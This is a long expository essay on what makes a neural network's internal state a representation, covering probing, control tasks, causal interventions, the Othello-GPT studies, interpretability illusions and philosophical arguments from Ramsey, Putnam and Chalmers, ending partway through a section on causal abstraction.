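# What makes a network's internal state a representation of a concept or rule

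## What does it mean to say that a network state represents something?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Engineers do not write these steps by hand but run a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. The result often works well without anyone knowing how. Interpretability research tries to explain how, and its mechanistic branch looks for the internal causes of what a network does. Most of that branch's findings are claims about representation, for example that a pattern of activity represents dogs or that a group of components represents the rule for adding numbers. Such claims raise a question similar to one that philosophers of mind have long asked about brains: what makes a physical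 state stand for something beyond itself?

Suppose a researcher studies a network that labels photographs and reports that "this direction represents dogs", where a direction is, roughly, a pattern of activity across many units. The report could mean at least four things:

- The state correlates with dogs. It is strong when the picture contains a dog and weak otherwise.
- The state drives dog-related output. If the researcher raises it artificially, the network labels more pictures "dog".
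- The state is about dogs, and not about fur, or snouts, or the sort of picture in which dogs tend to turn up.
- The state can be wrong about dogs. When a horse in bad light sets it off, that is a mistake, and not just one more item on the list of things the state responds to.

A state can have some of these properties without the others. It may correlate with the presence of dogs but affect nothing. Or it may push the output towards "dog" because it tracks lawns, if most dogs in the training photographs stood on one. Experiments can settle, at least in principle, whether a state correlates with something and whether it affects the output. It is much less clear how an experiment could settle what the state is about or whether it can be wrong. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, treat the philosopher Jerry Fodor's horse example as a problem that any serious theory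 of representation has to solve.

### Activations, layers, directions and circuits

A network consists of units, or "neurons", in successive layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier units by weights set during training, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for a given input. The activations in a layer form a list, or vector, which is a point in activation space, a space with one dimension per unit. In image networks, early layers often respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects.

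Most units in a network respond to more than one thing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes neurons as often "polysemantic", meaning that each responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network that has to encode more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look at directions. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across the units. To measure how far a state lies along it, researchers multiply each activation by the matching proportion and add the results. For example, with three units and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), activations of (5, 5, 9) score 7 and activations of (1, 0, 9) score 0.6. The third unit doesn't affect the score because its proportion is 0. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number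 of directions at nearly right angles to one another, so measuring along one picks up little of the others.

Much of the field goes further and assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes as a formula. Each concept Cᵢ has a vector cᵢ = emb(Cᵢ), and the network's internal state is the sum h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) cites a well-known example in which researchers amplified a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the network's output kept returning to the bridge. The formula describes how a state might encode several concepts at once, but it takes the concepts as given and doesn't explain what makes a vector represent a particular concept.

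A circuit is a set of components and connections that carry out an identifiable part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave a language model the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by "(N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". They traced three main paths, one from each of the last three words. Each path passes through components that promote the word's first letter and ends at a component that promotes "DAG" as a whole. They did this tracing in a substitute network made of more readable parts, which might work differently from the original, so they also disturbed the original at the corresponding places. The effects generally matched, with some deviations.

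One of the two main tools in such studies is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations. For instance, a probe might use one layer's activations to tell whether a picture contains a dog. If it succeeds on new pictures, that layer carries information about dogs in a form that this kind of classifier can extract.

An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see what changes downstream. If the output shifts as predicted, the state causally affects the output. Both probes and interventions can mislead, however. A probe may detect information that the network never uses, and an intervention may push the network into a condition it would never reach by itself.

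### Vehicle, content and functional role

Researchers often call the things they find "features", but they use the word inconsistently. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) write that weights connect features, which implies that features are inside the network, but also that neurons recognise dog-related features such as heads, which implies that features are parts of the dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for properties like the colour red, but also use it for directions and neurons.

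Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or mathematical item that does the representing, such as a neuron, or a direction or region in activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a property, an object or a rule. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Researchers who search a vision model for the right layer and units are looking for a vehicle, and they can find it exactly but still be wrong about its content, for example by concluding that it represents dogs when it represents only fluffy-looking things.

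A reader who commented on the post found a different ambiguity harder to keep straight, between features that researchers find by their statistical properties and features that they find by their effect on the whole computation. That effect is part of what philosophers call a state's functional role, which is its typical causes and effects within the system, including its effects on output. One could describe the functional role of the dog direction without saying that it represents dogs. Certain pixel patterns raise it, and it raises the number attached to output 47. Much of the philosophy of representation is a dispute over whether having such a role is enough for a state to have content or whether something more is needed.

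### Properties, concepts and rules

Claims about representation also differ in how much they attribute to a network state. The most modest claim is that the state represents a property. For example, a unit that responds to vertical edges represents, if it represents anything, the property of being a vertical edge at some spot in the image.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised across different contexts, and it allows for concepts with no human name. Philosophers usually treat having a concept as an ability of the whole system. On this view, a system that has the concept *dog* can apply the same idea to a photograph, a bark and a sentence, and can combine it with other ideas, as in the thought that no dog is a reptile. A detector that can only pick out dogs in photographs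 lacks the concept, even if it never makes a mistake. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a state might also represent an entire proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They consider it an open question how networks would build such contents out of smaller ones.

Rules are different again, because a rule divides outputs into right and wrong over a range of cases, including cases nobody has tried. Addition, the standard example, fixes one correct answer for every pair of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues report circuits that add small numbers. For such a circuit to *represent* addition, it must do more than give correct sums for the pairs they tested, but it is not obvious what else must be true. The vehicle is also harder to identify. It may be an arrangement of weights that stays the same from one input to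 the next, whereas a state that represents a dog depends on the picture.

### Loose and strict uses of the word

In machine learning, "representation" is a broad term. Landau and Keren describe its usual meaning as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, tries to sort out the word's senses. Under the most permissive sense it describes, any internal state that carries information about a thing represents that thing, so any function of the input counts unless it is constant. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement.

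Baker and colleagues also describe two stricter senses. A representation in the *usable* sense carries information that is relevant to the system's goals, or in a format the system could exploit, or both. Researchers commonly test the format with a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums. A representation in the *used* sense must make a difference downstream. Their example is a person who watches a field of moving dots and judges its overall direction. Parts of the nervous system carry potentially useful information about single dots and small clusters, but perhaps only some of these states contribute to the judgement. Only those states represent motion in the used sense.

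They decline to rank the three senses and say that each serves different research. That seems right, but the permissive sense doesn't allow for misrepresentation. Somebody who puts on glasses that flip the visual scene will reach to the wrong side of an object, and we would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet their brain states carry exactly as much information about its location as before, so if representing is only carrying information, their visual system hasn't misrepresented the location.

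In the strict use of the word, a representation must play the right kind of role in the system. For Landau and Keren, it is usually not enough that a state tracks some feature of the world. Williams and colleagues adopt a similar standard, on which a representation has the *function* of encoding information and so driving appropriate behaviour. They suspect that engineers use the word because they already assume this. *Representation in large language models* (2025) turns the standard into a test. Suppose a state in a language model varies with the truth of the sentences the model processes. If damaging that state leaves the model's handling of truth intact and only makes it worse at telling dogs from horses, the state does not represent truth in that context, even if a probe can read truth from it.

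Using the word "representation" loosely does no harm while the claims stay modest. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in a collection that Sprevak and Fallon summarise in *Intro to the Symposium*, even argue that vagueness about representation helps neuroscience because it leaves theorists with more options. It becomes a problem when someone collects evidence for the loose claim and then draws a conclusion that needs the strict one. Landau and Keren find this problem in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Its supporters take pairs of inputs, measure how similar each model's internal states are for each pair, and find that the patterns of similarity match better across models as the models improve. They infer that the models are converging on the structure of reality, but matching patterns do not show what any of the states is about. In a follow-up, Gröger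 and colleagues (2026) found that larger models also offer more chances for accidental matches, and that many of the reported effects disappeared once they corrected for this.

### Ramsey's job description challenge

In the mid-1980s, the philosopher William Ramsey was a graduate student in San Diego, where researchers were working on an earlier generation of neural networks as models of the mind. He kept asking how the internal nodes were supposed to function as representations. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he recalls that the reply was often a shrug and "what else could they be doing?"

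A theory of content explains why a representation means one thing rather than another, but it assumes that the state functions as a representation. Ramsey calls the task of explaining this function the job description challenge. To meet it, anyone who calls a state a representation has to show how the state's content matters to what the state does in the system.

Ramsey argues that many supposed representations are only receptors, states that some condition reliably sets off and that then set off something else. His own terms for such states are "relay circuits" and "causal mediators". *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) gives the example of the immune system, which responds reliably to infections although nobody would say that its role is to represent them. In his opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey complains that if such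 states did count as representations, one could hardly describe a non-representational account of the mind, since any mechanism with inner states that respond to inputs would qualify. It should be possible for the claim that a system works by representing things to turn out false.

Suppose that dogs in the input raise a network's activation along some direction, that raising it artificially produces the label "dog", and that suppressing it removes the label. A doorbell wire passes the same tests. A visitor pressing the button sends a current through it, a current from any other source also rings the bell, and cutting the wire silences the bell. We can explain all of this without saying that the wire represents visitors. Successful interventions show that a state matters causally, but they don't by themselves distinguish a representation from a relay.

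Ramsey accepts, with little reservation, that a system has representations when it solves a problem by running a model of some domain and parts of the model stand in for parts of the domain. He found such models in older, symbol-based theories of the mind but mostly not in neural networks. Some recent networks look like better candidates. Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, has internal states that track which squares hold which pieces. *Representation in large language models* counts these states as representations because they play the required part in the model's behaviour. If the network used them as a board to find legal moves, they would come much closer to Ramsey's idea of a model than a dog detector does, but it takes evidence to show that the network uses them this way.

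He is equally doubtful that a network's architecture as a whole represents its know-how. He thinks this only redescribes what the system is disposed to do. The objection applies directly to rules, since a circuit for addition is a piece of architecture. Ward extends the challenge to states that shape what a system does, and argues that such a state represents an outcome only if it can bring that outcome about through different behaviours. Otherwise it is just a trigger. By that test, the component that promotes "DAG" looks like a trigger, since it is labelled only as promoting one particular output.

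Ward lists several critics who think that Ramsey dismisses receptors too quickly, among them Robert Rupert, who denies that a scientific notion of representation has to match the everyday one. *Representation Re-construed* defends receptors but restricts them to systems that we construe as organisms. This would preserve much of neuroscience's talk of representation but leave it doubtful whether receptors in artificial networks qualify. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* is more useful for interpretability because it suggests an experiment in which researchers change the information that a state conveys without changing its causal role. If the organism then copes less well with its surroundings, the information contributed to its earlier success. Ramsey maintains his position in the collection that Sprevak and Fallon introduce, where he and John Krakauer argue that the causal-mediator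 account explains and predicts as well as current claims of neural representation do, and that the evidence should include how later computations use the state.

None of this rules out explaining representation by functional role. Ramsey himself looks for a functional role, but a more specific one than responding to dogs and causing "dog". So it remains open whether a sufficiently rich role is enough for a state to represent something, or whether the state also needs content fixed by its history of selection or training, a standard of correctness, an interpreter, or a place in a social practice. Rules raise a second problem, which would remain even if that question were answered. Ludwig Wittgenstein, and Saul Kripke in his reading of Wittgenstein, argued that everything a person has done, and everything about their inner states, fits more than one rule. If the argument applies to networks,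 no amount of work on the circuit could establish that it represents addition rather than another function that agrees with addition on every case so far.

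## What do decoding and intervention establish?

Most claims that a network represents a property rest on showing either that a probe can decode the property from the network's activations or that changing the activations changes the output in a way that fits the claim. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding bases a criterion on each kind of result. *Information* requires that the activations carry information about the property, and *Use* requires that the system use this information to perform its task. Harding also wants it to be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property, and she regards her criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not a definition.

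### Reading a property off the activations

Suppose a network works through a set of inputs. For each input s, the earlier layers produce an activation vector h(s), and the later layers turn that vector into an output. Let Z be the property of interest, for example whether a picture contains a dog. Harding measures what the activations h tell us about Z by their mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

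H(Z) is the entropy of Z, roughly how uncertain its value is before the activations h are known, and H(Z | h) is how uncertain it remains afterwards. If Z is whether a picture contains a dog, and half the pictures do, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the activations determine Z for every picture, H(Z | h) is 0 and the activations contain the full bit of information about Z.

This quantity is very hard to calculate directly for vectors with thousands of dimensions, but a probe gives a lower limit. A probe assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its loss is higher when it gives the right answer a lower probability. Its expected loss can't be smaller than H(Z | h), so a dog probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about dogs. For Harding, a system meets Information when someone can find a probe whose average loss on new inputs falls below some threshold.

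Decoding a concept from a layer's activations is an easy test to pass. Each layer computes its activations from the input, so no layer can carry more information about whether an image shows a dog than the pixels do. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from an encoding that loses nothing about the input. High accuracy might then show only that the probe has learned to detect dogs, as it could have done from the pixels.

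### Control tasks and what they subtract

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its vector. They then built a control task by assigning every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

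| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes were about equally accurate, but the large nonlinear probe learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is little evidence of what ELMo represents. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer did.

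Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes predicted part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify, and a probe can often predict part of speech from the word alone.

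This explanation also reveals a weakness in the method, since success on the control task depends partly on the representation and not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem when probing a model through prompts. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared. Other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that random labels cannot already be in the representation. That assumption does look doubtful, since a random tag depends only on the word, and the vectors contain plenty of information about the word.

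I would therefore treat selectivity as a measure of how much easier it is to extract the real property than an arbitrary labelling of the same items. *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes further and takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That inference is fair if encoding means Information, but not if it means Use.

Controls seem to work best when they target a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One of the paper's controls shuffles the success labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success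 rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes at the layers studied in the main text still beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination. These probes detect something besides position, but we still need an intervention to find out whether the model uses it.

### Removing the information and nothing else

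Harding's test for Use starts from the idea that if the network uses the information about Z in h(s), then removing that information, and changing nothing else, should make the output worse. Both removing the information and leaving everything else unchanged are hard to do.

The difficulty with removing the information is that we don't know how the later layers extract it. They contain no labelled "dog" entry for a researcher to erase. Harding's solution is to treat probes as stand-ins for the ways in which the later layers might read the property. An intervention a removes information about Z only if it makes *every* plausible and successful probe g less certain:

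H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

She suggests, as defeasible guides, that a plausible probe should be linear and no larger than it has to be.

Changing nothing else is just as difficult, since one vector carries information about many properties. Suppose an intervention meant to remove the grammatical number of a noun also scrambles the model's information about sentence structure. The model might then choose the wrong verb even if it never used the information about number. So Harding also requires the probes for every other property Y to output nearly the same probabilities before and after the intervention. In symbols, D(g(h(s)) || g(a(h(s)))) ≈ 0 for each such probe, where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

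Finally, the output has to get worse in the way the claim predicts. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If it loses the information that the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. A change to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1% might also count as an error, but it wouldn't support a claim about singular and plural.

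No experiment can check every probe and every property. Harding presents the definition as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees. Researchers can train several probes for each property, control for other properties that could explain the result, and compare the result with that of random changes of the same size.

### The Othello network

Work on Othello-GPT provides evidence from both decoding and intervention that the network represents the board. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A tile's colour therefore depends on much of the game so far.

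Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary is the 60 tiles where players can place a disc, and it receives neither the rules nor a picture of the board. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases for the random-move version, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% before any training. To test for memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it (a quarter of all possible games), and trained again. The error rate was still only 0.02%, which rules out recall of whole games.

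They then trained probes to classify each tile as empty, black or white. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong about half the time. Linear probes did better, but still got more than 20% of tiles wrong at every layer, and they did almost as well on a network with random weights, with errors of 27 to 29%. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the trained network's best layer, against 26.2% on the random one. This comparison partly addresses the worry that probes learn the task themselves, because a probe of the same size and type failed on the untrained network. But the trained network might have kept a tidy record of the moves, from which the nonlinear probe computed the colours.

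To test whether the network used the information, Li and colleagues chose a board position and a new state for one of its tiles. They then adjusted the network's activations step by step until the probe decoded the altered board. Later layers can restore the original board from parts of the network that the edit didn't reach, so the researchers repeated the adjustment layer by layer. If the network uses the board, its predicted moves should now match the legal moves on the altered board rather than those on the original.

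Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, report how well Li and colleagues' edit worked on 1,000 test positions. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The edits even worked for boards that no legal game could reach.

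Nanda and colleagues also found out why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than directly recording its colour. The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. To recover the colour, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. At the later layers, linear probes for mine, yours and empty were right on more than 99% of tiles, against about 75% for black, white and empty. This largely rules out the possibility that the probe was computing the board state itself, since a weighted sum can't simulate a game of Othello.

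In this result, the linear probe on an untrained network was right on only about 35% of tiles. That is worse than always answering "empty" and far below the 70% or more that Li and colleagues' figures imply, so their baseline is the fairer comparison.

The linear code also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed vector at every layer, and the average number of errors fell to 0.10. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" vector, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. This is strong evidence for Use. I don't think the intervention by itself confirms their interpretation of each direction, as they say it does, because Li and colleagues described the same states in terms of black and white, and their edits worked almost equally well. If we know whose turn it is, we can work out ownership from colour and colour from ownership, so both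 descriptions predict the same moves. The case for ownership rests on the simpler code and on the discovery that some of the network's components attend only to one's own moves or only to the opponent's.

The board representation only partly explains the network's play. If the network always computed legal moves from the board, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, the network may be able to find legal moves without using every tile. Yet editing the board representation still worked in the endgame, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use the board alongside something else.

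Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models. All seven reached up to 99% accuracy in a test that matches internal states to the board without supervision, and they learned similar board features. Yuan and Søgaard call this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier work, and it is stronger evidence that such models generally encode the board. But accuracy and similarity are evidence about Information, and the editing experiments are still the main reason to think that a network uses its encoding of the board.

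### How an intervention can wake an idle pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an intervention can change the output exactly as predicted without identifying a state the network uses. They studied a restricted form of interchange intervention, in which researchers take a state from one input, keep only the part that lies along a chosen direction, and insert that part while the network processes another input.

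The problem appears even in a network with three hidden units that should output the same number it receives as input.

- Unit A copies the input, but nothing downstream reads it.
- Unit B is always 0, but the output would add twice its value if it ever became active.
- Unit C copies the input, and the output adds its value once.

For an input of 4, units A, B and C hold (4, 0, 4) and the output is 4. For an input of 10, they hold (10, 0, 10) and the output is 10. In both cases, only C contributes to the output. Now suppose we patch from the second input into the first along the direction that weights A and B equally. The patch replaces the part of (4, 0, 4) along this direction, (2, 2, 0), with the corresponding part of (10, 0, 10), which is (5, 5, 0). The units then hold (7, 3, 4), and the output, which is twice B plus C, becomes 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. This is the result we would expect if the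 direction carried the input, but C still holds 4. The direction correlates with the input because of A, which has no effect on the output, and it affects the output because of B, which is normally 0.

Removing the direction can also mislead us. If we subtract (2, 2, 0), the units hold (2, −2, 4) and the output is 0, as if the network had lost its information about the input, but a simple linear probe on C remains as certain as before. The intervention therefore fails Harding's definition, which requires removing the information relative to every plausible probe. In practice, researchers train only a few probes and might not include one that can still read the information.

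Makelov and colleagues also found directions of this kind in a language model, both when it completed a sentence with the name of the person who receives something and when it recalled facts. They recommend gathering further evidence before trusting a patch. For example, researchers can remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patch again. In the three-unit network, this leaves only B, which is 0 for both inputs, so the patch does nothing.

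In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also argue that the illusions found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. But the reply doesn't change the arithmetic of the three-unit network, in which a perfect patch can run through a component that plays no part in normal operation. A successful patch therefore needs some supporting evidence from how the network operates without intervention. The exchange doesn't settle how often this problem arises in large models.

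### Features in untrained networks

Probes require the researcher to choose a property in advance, which sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers usually call these directions features. Another language model then describes each feature based on texts in which it is active, for example as "mentions of bridges". The feature gets a high interpretability score if the description predicts when the feature will be active in new text.

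Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied this procedure to language models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well as features from trained models. Even a random network preserves a good deal of information about its input, as the Othello baselines showed. A feature that is active whenever a certain word appears is easy to describe, and an untrained network can produce one.

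The finding shows that a good interpretability score is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned, because the score can't distinguish features that do from features that don't. It doesn't show that features in trained models are meaningless. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) adds that the score is only correlational evidence, since a description may predict when a feature is active even if the feature has no causal role.

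### Evidence of one kind, claims of another

Joshi and colleagues think researchers often state correlational findings in causal language. They classify claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three levels: which things occur together, what happens if we change something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not support claims at the next.

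If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a harmful request, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. They can't conclude that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it, because an earlier state could cause both the activations and the refusal. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, they can conclude that the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found the only refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new attempts to trick the model. Similarly, if damaging a circuit changes the model's behaviour, the circuit affects that behaviour, but interventions elsewhere might produce the same change.

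Joshi and colleagues are too pessimistic about the third level when they call counterfactual claims about what a model would have output for the same prompt "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Nobody can rerun the same patient without the drug, but a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt, with the same weights and one state changed, and see how the output changes. It is harder to know which changed state would amount to the model having recognised the request as harmful, because that depends on what the state means, which rerunning the network can't establish.

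### A claim about a large model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic released in July 2026, is a good case for testing these distinctions. Gurnee and colleagues claim that Anthropic's Claude models keep a small set of internal representations available for report and reasoning, alongside much more automatic processing. They compare this set to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain which information people can consciously access.

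Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, assigns a direction at each layer to every word (or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. To find the direction for "spider", the researchers calculate how small changes to a state would alter the model's tendency to say "spider", now or later in the text, and average the results over a thousand prompts. To read a state, they measure how far it lies along each word's direction and list the words with the highest scores. They call the set of states they can build from a few of these directions the J-space.

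In one experiment, the model completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swap the state's values along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changes from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps made the answer matching the swapped-in concept the model's top prediction in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

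The readouts bear on Information. Researchers don't train the lens on labelled examples of spiders, so it can't learn the task from labels as an ordinary probe can. When researchers tell the model to think about citrus fruits while it copies an unrelated sentence, "orange" appears in the lens. In the baseline without such an instruction, target concepts almost never appear.

The swaps are evidence for Use, and the output changes specifically enough to meet Harding's demand for an expected effect. Swapping the animals also took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth. This counts against a rival explanation that Gurnee and colleagues consider, that the "ant" direction already contains a bit of "6", because both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

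Another experiment tested how much of what a probe detects affects the network's answer. The researchers built a probe for each unspoken intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. Only about 10 to 15% of the variance in a typical probe lay in the J-space. Yet swapping that part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, the remainder's effect fell to 6%. So most of what the probe detected contributed little to the answer except through the J-space.

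Whether the model uses a state also depends on the task. Given a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot a switch to another language. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named French and chose Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. On Harding's account, we can say that the J-space state represents the language for the first two tasks but not for the others. *Representation in large language models* objects to making representation relative to tasks, since a map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets between any two points, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. This seems right about maps, but a state that the model uses for only some language-related tasks is less like a map.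 The model must track the passage's language somewhere else when it writes the next sentence.

The swaps leave two parts of Harding's ideal unmet. They preserve everything at right angles to the two chosen directions, but J-lens directions overlap, so exchanging "spider" for "ant" may also alter other information in the state, such as information about insects. The comparison of depths addresses one such side effect, on the answer itself, but doesn't show that every other property stays the same.

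Choosing directions by their effect on the output doesn't exclude idle pathways either. In the three-unit network, that method would select a direction with twice as much weight on B, the idle unit, as on C, the working one. Patching along it from the input 10 into the input 4 would again give an output of exactly 10, with four fifths of the change coming through B. The way the J-lens is constructed therefore doesn't rule out that the swaps in Claude work through idle pathways, although the agreement between readouts and swaps across many tasks makes this less likely.

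The "spider" direction is named for the word that a state along it tends to make the model say. The experiments show that this state also helps determine the number of legs the model gives, so it does more than trigger the word. But they don't establish whether it represents spiders, the word "spider" or web-spinning animals in general, because any of these would lead the model to answer 8.

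## Can any algorithm be found in any network?

A network runs a particular algorithm only if several of its internal states correspond to the algorithm's steps and affect one another as those steps do. Philosophers call this relation implementation. It matters for representation because a network that answers a question by first working out whether two shapes match presumably has some state that represents whether they match. But researchers can only compare a network with an algorithm by translating activations into the algorithm's terms, and they choose the translation. If any translation is allowed, they might find almost any algorithm they look for.

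### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers encountered this problem long before interpretability research began. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a simple model of a computer with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. His main argument concerns automata that take no input. Suppose one of them has two states, A and B, and its rules make it alternate between them. Over four seconds it goes through A, B, A, B.

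A rock's temperature drifts and its atoms move, so its exact physical state is different in each of the four seconds. We can call these states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. If we define "A" as being in s₁ or s₃, and "B" as being in s₂ or s₄, the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. We could do the same for any other automaton and any other object, so we would learn nothing about an object from the claim that it implements an automaton. John Searle reached a related conclusion from his claim that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

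David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. The automaton's rules also determine what it would have done in other circumstances. If it had started in B, for example, it would have gone to A. Nothing makes the corresponding claim true of the rock, which might have entered some fifth state that the mapping leaves out. Chalmers holds that a system implements a computation only if these counterfactuals are also true of it.

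That requirement is too weak by itself, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings can meet it for any automaton that takes no input. Chalmers therefore also required structure, replacing the automaton's single state with a list of components, like the memory cells of a computer. Each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the components do.

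### An equality network worked by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the theory of causal abstraction to make this kind of requirement exact. (Harding also proposed the Information and Use criteria.) The paper treats the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention replaces one or more of these functions, most simply by holding a variable at a fixed value.

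Let L be the network and H the algorithm. One translation, τ, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. Another, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention i on the network,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

We get the same answer whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. In the simplest case, called constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two groups.

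Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have used to test for abstract thought in children and animals. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs, such as two identical shapes and two identical faces, or if they match in neither. The answer is "no" if they match in only one. Chimpanzees and two-year-olds can do this with some symbolic help, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

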